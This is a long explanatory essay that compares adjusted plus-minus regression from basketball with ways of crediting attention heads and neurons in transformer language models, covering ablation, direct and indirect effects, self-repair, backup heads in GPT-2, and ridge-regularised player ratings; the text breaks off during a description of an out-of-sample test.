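# Crediting the indirect contributions of neural network components with plus-minus regression from team sports

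## What does it mean to contribute indirectly?

Plus-minus regression, a method from sports statistics, estimates how much each player adds to a team's results using only the score and a record of who was playing. Researchers can run the same calculation on a neural network, treating its components as the players and its output as the score. In both settings, it is hard to credit a player or component that contributes indirectly, because its work shows up in the measurements of another's contribution.

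A basketball player who sets screens but rarely scores contributes indirectly. Setting a screen means standing in a defender's path so that a teammate is free to shoot. If the shot goes in, the scorekeeper credits the shooter with two points and may also credit a passer with an assist, but records nothing for the screener. *Adjusted Plus-Minus* (Ilardi, 2007) lists screens, along with chasing loose balls and altering opponents' shots, among the contributions that never reach the box score, the standard table of statistics such as points, rebounds and assists. The team's margin over its opponents does reflect such contributions, since a basket scored off a good screen counts in full.

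The problem is worse in some sports than in others. Rosenbaum (2004), in *Measuring How NBA Players Help Their Teams Win*, contrasted basketball with baseball, where play consists of repeated contests between one pitcher and one batter and individual statistics measure a player's contribution well. Rosenbaum also thought people overstate the difference, because ordinary game statistics capture much, though not all, of basketball's teamwork.

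A player's raw plus-minus is the number of points by which their team outscores its opponents while they are on the court, over a game or a season. Some versions compare this figure with the team's margin while the player is on the bench. Hockey teams have kept the statistic since the 1950s, and it came into use in basketball in the early 2000s.

The screener now gets credit, but so does every teammate on the court. *Lecture 4*, a set of university course notes on player ratings, works out raw plus-minus for the 2024–25 season of the NBA, the main North American basketball league. Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, the league's Most Valuable Player that season, comes first with 888. His teammate Luguentz Dort, whose reputation rests mainly on defence, is second with 561. Two more teammates are third and sixth, and the one in third, Isaiah Joe, mostly came off the bench. It is much more likely that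 these three are good players who spent a lot of time on the court with Gilgeous-Alexander than that one team had four of the league's six best players. Raw plus-minus also underrates skilled players on weak teams, as Jacobs (2026) points out in *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era*. Opponents affect the figure too, since some players mostly face the other team's reserves.

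So the box score gives the screener too little credit, and raw plus-minus gives the screener's teammates credit for the screen. Analysts responded with adjusted plus-minus, a regression of the scoring margin on who was playing. In *Adjusted Plus-Minus*, a follow-up with ratings for the 2007–08 season, Barzilai and Ilardi write that the method captures screens and other unrecorded work.

### A network as a running sum

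Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, face a similar problem when they try to score each internal part of a model by how much it contributes to the output. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) call this task component attribution in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. A component can be anything that a researcher can switch off separately, from a single neuron to a whole layer.

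Much of this work concerns transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). To predict the next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

The model represents each position in the text with a vector, a long list of numbers that starts out as a stored representation of the token at that position. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The first block consists of several attention heads. Each head computes weights over the current position and the earlier ones, then brings a weighted sum of information from those positions to the current one. Only attention heads move information between positions. The second block is a feedforward network, or MLP (multilayer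 perceptron), which processes each position's vector separately.

Both blocks add their outputs to the vector rather than overwriting it, so at any depth the vector equals the original token representation plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs up to that point. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they describe components as "reading from" and "writing to" it. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles from the AI company Anthropic, defines reading as taking a linear projection of the stream, and writing as adding a linear projection of the component's own result to the stream.

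After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, spell out what follows from this. Multiplying a sum gives the same answer as multiplying each part and then adding, so the logit of a token *w* splits into one term per component:

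logit of *w* = (original token vector) · *u* + (output of head 1) · *u* + … + (output of last MLP) · *u*

Here *u* is the column of the unembedding matrix for *w*, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. This decomposition is like a basketball box score, and an unusually good one, because it lists every part of the logit next to the component that contributed it.

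### Switching a component off

Coaches substitute players for their own reasons, so analysts get data without having to arrange the substitutions. In a network, the researcher has to make the substitutions by ablation, which means replacing a component's output or weights with an uninformative value and running the network again. The fall in the logit, or in another chosen measure of performance, shows how much the network depended on that component for that input.

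Three replacement values are common. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, drawn at random.

The choice of replacement value affects what an ablation measures. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can hurt performance: deletion, which removes the information the component carried about this input, and spoofing, which introduces wrong information through the replacement value. Suppose a head passes on the fact that a question concerns France, and resampling swaps in its output from a question about Japan. The logit for "Paris" may now fall both because the information about France is missing and because later components receive information about Japan. Only the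 first effect reflects how much the head was contributing. Replacing a component's output with zeros can cause a related problem. If that output is never near zero in normal operation, later components receive an input unlike any they received in training, and their response may tell us little about the intact network.

Li and Janson propose replacing the output with whichever constant harms performance least on average. A constant carries no information about the particular input, so it deletes as much as any other input-independent replacement does. Using a random replacement amounts to picking a constant at random, which on average cannot do better than always using the best constant. If zeros or resampled values do worse than the best constant, the additional harm must therefore come from spoofing.

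Plus-minus has a similar problem in sports. Rosenbaum observed that when it compares a team with and without a player, it measures the player's value relative to the substitute. A decent starter looks indispensable if the substitute is terrible. An ablation score likewise compares a component with its replacement, so a badly chosen replacement inflates the score.

### Direct, total and indirect effects

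The network's version of the screen needs only two heads. An early head writes some information into the residual stream. A later head reads that information and, on the strength of it, writes a vector that raises the right logit. The early head can then affect the output by two routes:

- early head → residual stream → logits
- early head → residual stream → later head → residual stream → logits

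*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses the language of causal inference to separate a component's direct and indirect effects on the output. The total effect of changing a component is the change in the output when everything downstream is free to respond. To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes the component but holds all the others at their values from the intact run, so the change cannot reach the output through them. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher keeps the component at its normal value and gives the later components the values they would have had under the ablation.

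Ferrando and colleagues describe a simplified transformer with two layers, each containing one attention head reduced to a single matrix. The logit in this model is a sum over four paths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for the token "Paris" the direct path from input to output contributes 1.0, the path through the early head alone 0.2, the path through the later head alone 0.5, and the path through both 2.5. The logit is then 4.2.

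Zeroing the early head removes both paths that pass through it and lowers the logit by 2.7, to 1.5. This drop of 2.7 is the head's total effect. If the later head's output is held at its intact value during the ablation, the logit falls by only 0.2, which is the early head's direct effect. The later head has nothing downstream of it, so its direct and total effects are the same. Counting a fall in the logit as credit gives the following results.

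| | Early head | Later head |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Indirect effect | 2.5 | 0 |
| Total effect | 2.7 | 3.0 |

The early head has almost no direct effect, but its total effect is nearly equal to the later head's. The two measures differ only in how they credit the shared path, which contributes 2.5. Direct effects credit all of it to the later head, while total effects credit the full amount to each head, so the two total effects add up to 5.7 even though removing both heads has an effect of only 3.2. Both measures are correct for what they define, but neither determines how to divide credit between two heads that depend on each other.

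In a full transformer, the early head can help the later head in more ways. Its output can become part of what the later head copies, as in the example, or it can change the later head's attention weights, and so change which positions that head takes information from. The second way is perhaps more like a screen.

### How researchers measure them

Measuring direct effects requires no ablation, and a single run of the network is enough to score every component. The researcher multiplies each component's output vector by the unembedding column for the token of interest, which gives that component's term in the sum above. This method is called direct logit attribution, and *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) also describes it as a measure of direct effect.

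Just before the unembedding, a transformer rescales the final vector by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so the logit is not strictly a sum of separate terms. McGrath and colleagues fix the factor at its value in the intact run, which makes the terms add up. Their derivation also shows that the projection differs from the direct effect as defined only by the replacement value's own projection onto the logit, which is zero for zero ablation and usually negligible for well-chosen resampled values. A single logit also has no absolute meaning, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore subtract the average logit first, or use the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens, such as "Paris" and "Rome".

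Researchers measure a component's total effect by ablation, which means replacing the component's output, letting the network recompute everything after it, and comparing the new logit with the old one. This takes at least one extra run per component, and more with resampling, where a single replacement value gives a noisy estimate. To isolate an indirect effect, researchers can use path patching, which replaces a component's output only where it enters chosen later components. However, the number of possible paths grows quickly with depth, and researchers have to choose which ones to test.

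Both basic measures are still in everyday use. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), for example, uses direct logit attribution and mean ablation to study specialised attention heads. But the two measures give high scores to different kinds of component. According to McGrath and colleagues, units inside an active circuit (a group of components that jointly perform some task) have high indirect effects, while units at its end have high direct effects. Some components have a direct effect of zero by construction. The model computes its next-token logits from the last position in the text, so a head that writes only at an earlier position can affect them only if a later head carries its contribution forward. Direct logit attribution therefore gives such a head a score of zero, however much the answer depends on it.

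Single ablation switches off one component while all the others stay in place. In the two-head example, it correctly credits the early head with 2.7. It can understate a head's contribution when a second head could do the same job, or when a later component offsets part of the damage from losing an earlier one, which researchers call self-repair. The example includes neither case. The method from sports switches off many random sets of components, records the output each time, and fits a regression that estimates every component's contribution across all those partial line-ups. Shapley values, a rule from game theory, also average over partial line-ups, but in a different way. Both methods need many more runs of the network than direct logit attribution, which needs only one. Which of these methods credits the early head correctly, and how much computation does each require?

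## What do direct effects and single ablations miss?

In the two-head example, the early head's total effect was larger than its direct effect because ablating it also spoiled the later head's contribution. The same should be true of most components in a real network, since later components that read their output should do worse without it. The total effect would be smaller than the direct effect only if later components helped the right answer more when part of their usual input was missing.

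### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues observed this reversal in the language model Chinchilla 7B. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally, and treated each attention or MLP layer as one component. They defined a layer's direct effect as its own term in the logit of the model's top-ranked next token, and measured its total effect by resample ablation, with replacement outputs from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect exceeded the total effect, and the two measures correlated well only in the late layers.

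To find out why, they compared every later layer's direct effect before and after an ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 raised the top token's logit by much more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Many MLP layers had been lowering the top token's logit in the intact model, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and these layers lowered it by less after the ablation.

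The sum of these later changes is the compensation for the ablation. It tracked the ablated layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in the changes between the intact and ablated networks. That figure measures how predictable the compensation was rather than the share of the loss it restored. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. When layer 23 was ablated, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers erasing less, but attention layers contributed more when earlier layers were ablated.

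The gap between direct and total effects can be larger for individual components. *AtP* (2024), which tests a fast gradient-based approximation to ablation, reports two components whose direct effects were about 5 and 12 times their total effects.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show how a total effect can vanish. The output is *y* = *x* + *f*, where *x* is the output of an early component and *f* is the response of a later one. Normally, *x* equals an input value *u*. Suppose a researcher sets *x* to zero.

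- Erasure: *f* is always −*x*. The output is zero before the ablation and zero after it.
- Replacement: *f* is zero as long as *x* equals *u*, and equals *u* otherwise. The output is *u* before the ablation and *u* after it.

In both cases the early component has a direct effect of *u* and a total effect of zero, so the two standard measures are the same whether the later component cancels the early one or can replace it. Yet under erasure the early component makes no difference to the output while the later one is working, whereas under replacement the output depends on having at least one of the two.

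### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-documented case of compensation comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56.

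Three heads, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. They are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Earlier heads detect that "John" occurs twice and steer the name movers' attention away from it, much like players setting screens for a teammate. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, called negative name movers, lower the logit of the name that the name movers copy.

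They then mean-ablated all three name movers at once, using average outputs from similar sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they measured direct effects again, other heads had become the main contributors, and they labelled eight of these "backup name mover heads". Four of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers. The other four vary in what they do, and head 11.2, for instance, attends more to "John" and copies that name. The negative name movers changed too, and 10.7 went from lowering the logit difference to raising it.

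Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Chinchilla 7B shows similar compensation despite being trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much this redundancy distorts a single head's score. They ran GPT-2 small on normal sentences and replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three random names. They also did the reverse, inserting one head's normal output into a run on the random-name sentence. Removing head 9.9 from the normal run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, while inserting it alone into the other run raised it by 2.58. The head ranks first of 144 by insertion and twelfth by removal, and the four backups that resemble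 name movers drop from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128.

However, insertion gives almost no credit to most of the nine early heads that detect the repeated name, because their output is useful only in combination with other heads. Removal ranks all nine in the top 26. So in this circuit, single ablation works well for components that enable others but badly for those that have substitutes.

Single ablation also does badly at finding the backup heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-2's heads by their single-ablation effects and checked whether the eight backups ranked highest. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That figure rose to 94% when they measured each head's effect again with the name movers already ablated and ranked heads by how much the effect had grown. It was only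 about 40% when they instead ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

They also proved that, in some cases, no score that examines one component at a time in the intact network can identify a component's contribution. A backup that has no effect until another component fails can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that never matters.

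### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from chosen tasks to ordinary text, and from whole layers to individual heads. Their definition of self-repair covers any offsetting change, whatever produces it:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Resample ablation brings that contribution to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

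Rushing and Nanda examined each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest, and found self-repair in many heads in later layers across several model families. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation, and identified two mechanisms that produce part of it.

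One is the rescaling just before the unembedding, which divides the final vector by a factor *S* proportional to the vector's length. If a head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the vector, removing it makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller factor *S*′, and every remaining contribution grows. For a head with no components after it, this gives

change in the logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct effect

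If the head from the example above has an invented original logit of 15 and a ratio *S*/*S*′ of 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale produces nearly all of the apparent repair, although no later head or MLP has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this number as only a rough indication.

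Rushing and Nanda traced the other mechanism, erasure, to individual neurons. Suppose an early component adds *x* to a logit, and a later neuron reads that output and subtracts 0.7*x*. The early component's direct effect is *x*. Zeroing the component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. A few neurons account for much of the erasure. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the strongest compensating neuron offset 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved differ between prompts. For one head in the much smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda give no overall share for neurons because they thought slight changes to the set-up could alter it.

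They also suggest, more speculatively, that heads in several layers may be able to do the same task. The first to do it would also write a signal that the task is complete, and a later head would do the task if that signal were missing. When they gave GPT-2's backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, the backups began copying the name, which supports this idea. However, some basic kinds of head, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to have substitutes, which is evidence against it.

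### Ablation as a dose

An ablation compares only two states of a network, so it cannot show whether a later component switches on when an earlier one fails or always responds in proportion to the earlier one's output. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the earlier component's output in steps to distinguish these cases.

In the main task used by Ahmad and colleagues, four models with seven to nine billion parameters each judge whether a statement is true or false. The statements come in pairs, one true and one false, that differ in a single detail. The outcome is the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, account for slightly more than half of the total effect on this margin.

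Let *a* be a core neuron's activation on one statement and *a*′ its activation on the partner statement. The midpoint is *m* = (*a* + *a*′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = *a*′ − *a*. Setting the neuron to any value *v* then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

At a dose of 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, and at −1 it takes the value it would have on the partner statement. At 0 it takes the midpoint of those two values, so it carries no information about which of the two statements the model is reading.

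Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. On the true statement, *m* is 4 and Δ is −4. Replacing the activation with the average, 4, gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −2, which moves the neuron twice as far from the midpoint as the false statement would. A researcher who zeroes this neuron to delete information instead inserts a strong signal for "false". Resample ablation gives a dose near 1 or −1, depending on whether the replacement comes from a true or a false statement. These are cases of what Li and Janson call spoofing, which the dose quantifies.

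Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later parts of the models contributed to the margin at each dose. Most of the parts were single neurons, and the others were directions in the output of heads or MLP layers. A part's contribution is the amount by which the margin falls when its activation takes the value it would have on the partner statement. For doses between −1 and 1, they argue, the contribution of a part *r* follows a straight line:

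*E*(λ) = own + γλ

The constant is the part's contribution at dose zero, and the slope γ describes how the core's signal reaches the verdict through this part. A part with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on, and one with a negative slope is a counterweight.

For example, one neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B has a constant of −0.33 and a slope of −0.73 on true statements. With the core intact it contributes −1.06, which works against the right answer. It contributes −0.33 at dose 0 and +0.40 at dose −1. A researcher who compared only the intact network with the network at dose 0 would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.73 and might conclude that it had begun to compensate. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the neuron was already opposing the core, and the ablation removed that opposition.

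Of the 81 parts, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive. These slopes show that the parts respond to the core, but not that the response is a straight line. Straight lines fitted to doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. But those doses lie between the fitted ones, so a straight line would do well on this test for any smooth response, and a gentle curve through the same three points did better. The responses level off beyond a dose of −1. The results therefore support a smooth, roughly proportional response and count against an abrupt switch in most of the parts tested. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold more widely, because the researchers chose parts whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

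Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten of the circuit's heads are in layers 10 and 11, where they can receive the core's output. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, seven times the next largest. Two heads, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no reliable response. The tenth, 11.10, had a curved response that became straight once the core included 10.7.

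### Replacement or released opposition?

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already explained why head 10.7 opposes the name movers. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes a second "love" less likely. Ablating the name movers leaves much less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair in the indirect-object task to the two negative name movers. Other heads also compensated, although they had not been strongly negative beforehand.

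In the intact network, a compensating head lowers the right answer's logit if it is an opponent, and has little or no effect if it is a backup. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of removing individual heads, both with the name movers intact and with them ablated. The table lists their results beside the slopes from Ahmad and colleagues. A positive effect means that the head helps the right answer.

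| Head | Label given by Wang and colleagues | Effect once the name movers are ablated | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | Changes from −1.25 to +0.27 | −0.89 |
| 11.2 | Backup | Changes from −0.36 to +0.24 | −0.13 |
| 10.2 | Backup | Rises from +0.05 to +0.31 | −0.08 |
| 10.6 | Backup | Rises by 0.10 | Not reliably different from zero |
| 11.9 | Backup | Rises by 0.07 | −0.02 |
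| 10.10 | Backup | Almost unchanged | −0.02 |
| 10.1 | Backup | Almost unchanged | Not reliably different from zero |
| 9.0 | Backup | Almost unchanged | Out of the core's reach |

The label "backup" covers heads that behave in three different ways. Heads 10.7 and 11.2 fit the opposition account, since both hurt the right answer in the intact model. Both help it once the name movers are removed, so they do more than stop opposing it. Head 10.2 looks like an ordinary backup, since it has almost no effect until the name movers are gone. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 hardly respond to the removal, even though they copy names much as the name movers do. Head 9.0 could not respond to the loss of 9.6 or 9.9, because it is in the same layer and receives nothing from them.

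This weakens the claim that compensation in GPT-2 is only released opposition. Head 10.2 counts as a counterweight because its slope is negative, but a negative slope means only that the head contributes less when the core contributes more. A backup that responds gradually would also have a negative slope, even if it never hurt the right answer. Gong and colleagues found that backups do respond gradually, contributing more as more of the name movers are ablated.

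Another of their experiments does not settle whether the eight backup heads replace the name movers or oppose them. With the name movers ablated, holding the backups at their normal outputs removed a further 0.57 of the logit difference. Either mechanism would produce this drop, because holding an opposing head at its normal output keeps its opposition in place. Ahmad and colleagues say they cannot rule out components that are unconnected to the core in the intact network and become active only under ablation. On present evidence, both mechanisms operate in this small circuit.

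### What a low score means for credit

A low single-ablation score can mean that a component is unimportant, that it has a backup, or that another component opposes it. Unimportance is the hardest of these to establish, because the component must make little difference no matter which other components are removed. A result proved by Gong and colleagues implies that no amount of testing one component at a time can show whether a component is unimportant.

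If a component has a backup, its low single-ablation score reflects how well the backup replaces it, much as a good starter looks dispensable on a team with an equally good reserve. For example, removing head 9.9 lowers performance by 0.29, but inserting it alone raises performance by 2.58. Head 9.9 should get much more credit than single ablation gives it, but the heads that can replace it should get some too, and single ablation may give all of them almost none.

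With opposition, by contrast, the low score is correct in one sense. In the example with *x* and −0.7*x*, removing the early component reduces the total by only 0.3*x* as long as the opposing neuron is still there. But the neuron's own single-ablation score is −0.7*x*, so the two scores add up to −0.4*x*, while the pair together contributes +0.3*x*. The direct effects, *x* and −0.7*x*, do add up correctly, but they give the neuron a fixed penalty even though it subtracts nothing when the early component is absent.

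A researcher can tell the cases apart by ablating components together. An important component's effect grows when either its backup or its opponent is removed, so it is more informative to measure the effect of the backup or opponent. When the important component is removed, a backup's effect rises from near zero, while an opponent's negative effect shrinks towards zero or becomes positive, as with head 10.7.

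The contribution of a large group of heads can change sign in the same way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact and subtract 1.08 when it is ablated. Any single number for their contribution therefore depends on which other heads are active.

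## How does adjusted plus-minus credit a player?

Adjusted plus-minus (APM) gives each basketball player a single number, even though a player's value, like that of an attention head in GPT-2, can depend on the rest of the lineup. It fits all of a season's lineups at once, so a player's rating is usually based on many different sets of teammates and opponents.

### From stints to ratings

The analyst first cuts every game into stints, which are stretches of play without substitutions. Each stint is one observation. Every player has a variable *x*, which equals 1 if the player is on the court for the home team, −1 if on the court for the away team, and 0 otherwise. The outcome *y* is the home team's scoring margin per 100 possessions, where a possession is one team's turn with the ball. If the home team outscores the visitors 9–5 while each side has 8 possessions, the margin is 4 and *y* is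 50. The regression is

*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ + error

Here *b*₀ is the home advantage and every other *b* is one player's rating. Only ten players are on the court, so the predicted margin is the home advantage plus the ratings of the five home players minus those of the five visitors.

Most stints are very short. In the database that Jacobs built from video of old games, they average 3.4 possessions, and one basket in a one-possession stint moves *y* by 200 or more. Analysts therefore use weighted least squares, which chooses the ratings that minimise

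sum over stints of: possessions × (*y* − predicted *y*)²

Cauchois (2019), in *Regularized Adjusted Plus Minus*, a set of lecture notes, shows how these ratings relate to raw plus-minus. With equally long stints and no home advantage, they satisfy one equation per player:

raw plus-minus = stints played × own rating + sum over teammates (stints together × teammate's rating) − sum over opponents (stints against × opponent's rating)

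Suppose a team has a star, a screener and a passenger who adds nothing. Everyone else on the court is average and has a rating of zero. The three appear in four stints of equal length.

| Stint | On the court | Margin per 100 possessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Star, screener, passenger | +10 |
| 2 | Star, passenger | +6 |
| 3 | Star | +6 |
| 4 | Screener | +4 |

Adding up the margins gives the star 22, the passenger 16 and the screener 14, so raw plus-minus ranks the passenger above the screener. The equations are

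- 22 = 3 × star + 1 × screener + 2 × passenger
- 14 = 1 × star + 2 × screener + 1 × passenger
- 16 = 2 × star + 1 × screener + 2 × passenger

and their solution is 6 for the star, 4 for the screener and 0 for the passenger. The screener gets full credit without scoring a point, because the margin is 4 points better in stint 1 than in stint 2. The passenger gets none, because the margin is the same in stints 2 and 3.

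Analysts describe such a rating as a player's effect "holding the other players constant". Rosenbaum explains the phrase by imagining that a replacement takes the player's place while the four teammates and five opponents stay the same. The rating is the predicted change in the margin. This prediction is the same for any nine other players, because the regression gives every player one fixed value and adds the values up.

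### Rosenbaum's ratings

Rosenbaum fitted this regression to two NBA seasons, 2002–03 and 2003–04, each with more than 60,000 stints. He gave the second season twice the weight of the first, and gave more weight to the ends of close games and little or none to play after the result was settled. Because both teams always have five players, adding the same amount to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so the regression needs a reference point. Rosenbaum used the players with fewer than 250 minutes over the two seasons, treated as a single player, and then shifted the scale so that the average player had a rating of zero.

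Kevin Garnett ranked first by a wide margin, at 19.3 points per 100 possessions better than an average player. Most of the others in the top ten were recognised stars, but Rosenbaum considered nine of the top 20 to be outliers. Six of these nine had standard errors between 4.3 and 6.3. A standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value through chance alone, so a rating with a standard error of 5 could easily be 10 points too high or too low. That range would cover most of the difference between an ordinary player and the best in the league.

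Ilardi gives the example of Rajon Rondo, a first-year player with limited minutes who ranked 16th among the regulars in the 2006–07 season, with a rating of 5.59 and a standard error of 3.12. Given those figures, Rondo was almost certainly better than average, but had about a 40% chance of not belonging in the top 20. In the next season's table, which Ilardi and Barzilai published as *Adjusted Plus-Minus Ratings*, his rating was −4.67. Garnett had joined Rondo's team by then, so chance may not explain the whole drop, but a team that had relied on the first rating would have been badly misled. Standard errors in that table run from about 1.2 to 2.2 for players with at least 2,000 minutes, and reach 4.55 for one who played 303.

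To steady his ratings, Rosenbaum ran a second regression, with the players' APM ratings as the outcome and 14 box-score statistics as the explanatory variables. It estimates how many points of APM usually go with each statistic. For a typical player, one more assist per 40 minutes went with 1.14 more points per 100 possessions, and one more defensive rebound with only 0.11. Applying these weights to a player's own statistics gives a second, much less noisy rating. Rosenbaum then averaged the two:

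overall rating = *a* × APM rating + (1 − *a*) × statistical rating

He chose *a* separately for each player, between 10% and 90%, to minimize the standard error of the result. The noisier a player's APM rating, the more the overall rating depends on the box score.

This brings back part of the original problem, because a little-used screener with modest statistics gets a rating close to what those statistics predict, however much the screens helped the team. Rosenbaum's second regression includes minutes per game, and with the other statistics equal, a player who averages 40 minutes rates 2.16 points higher than one who averages 20. He suggests that coaches notice contributions such as good defence and reward them with playing time. The screener can therefore get some credit for the screens, but only if the coach notices their value and gives the screener more minutes.

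### Pulling ratings towards zero

Sill (2010), in *Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing*, steadied the ratings without using the box score. He replaced least squares with ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large ratings. The ratings now minimise

sum over stints of: possessions × (*y* − predicted *y*)² + λ × (sum of squared ratings)

The result is regularized adjusted plus-minus, or RAPM. When λ is zero it is ordinary APM, and a larger λ pulls every rating closer to zero. In matrix form, with the players' variables in **X**, the possession counts on the diagonal of **W** and the identity matrix **I**, the solution is

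**b** = (**X**ᵀ**WX** + λ**I**)⁻¹ **X**ᵀ**Wy**

The penalty is equivalent to a prior belief about how good players are. Suppose an analyst believes, before seeing any games, that true ratings are normally distributed around zero with variance τ². Suppose also that the margin in a stint of *q* possessions varies by chance with variance σ²/*q*. The most probable ratings, given the games and the prior, are then the ridge ratings with λ = σ²/τ².

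Sill chose λ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model on most of the data and checking its predictions on the rest. The best λ was 2,000 for one season of data and 3,000 for three, which correspond to priors with standard deviations of 3.32 and 2.71 points. With a standard deviation of about 3, roughly 95% of players should have true ratings between −6 and 6, which Sill found reasonable. A true rating of 19.3 would then be more than six standard deviations from average.

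If all of a player's teammates and opponents were average, the ridge rating would be the player's average margin multiplied by *n*/(*n* + λ), where *n* is the number of possessions played. With λ at 2,000, a player who averaged +8 would get a rating of 4 after 2,000 possessions but only 0.7 after 200. The prior therefore mostly determines the ratings of players who hardly appear. Jacobs warns that in his database, ratings based on fewer than about 500 recorded possessions carry no information about how good the players were.

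Ridge regression also moves credit between teammates. The next table shows its results for the four invented stints, each with a weight of 1.

| | Raw plus-minus | Least squares | Ridge, λ = 1 | Ridge, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 22 | 6 | 3.90 | 1.46 |
| Screener | 14 | 4 | 2.76 | 0.96 |
| Passenger | 16 | 0 | 1.81 | 1.01 |

Ridge regression shares credit among players who appear together, because two moderate ratings incur a smaller penalty than one large one. The passenger now gets some of the star's credit, despite deserving none. As λ grows, the ratings become proportional to raw plus-minus, and by λ = 10 the passenger's rating is higher than the screener's.

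In an example without chance variation, this can only make the ratings worse. But suppose the star has a bad spell in stint 3, and the margin is 0 instead of +6. That was the only stint in which the star played without the passenger, so least squares now reverses their ratings, giving the star 0 and the passenger 6. With λ = 1, the star falls from 3.90 to 1.62 and the passenger rises from 1.81 to 3.24. The order is still wrong, but both ratings move much less than under least squares. Ridge regression introduces some systematic error but is less sensitive to luck, so whether it helps depends on how noisy real games are.

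### Sill's test on later games

Ilardi had written that the real test of APM would be its ability to predict future results. Sill ran such a test with data from the 2006–07 to 2008–09 seasons. He held back the games of March and April 2009, fitted each model on earlier games, and used the ratings to predict the margin of every stint in those March and April games. He converted the predictions from points per 100 possessions into points, summed them for each game, and compared each total with the actual margin. The measure of error is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual margins.

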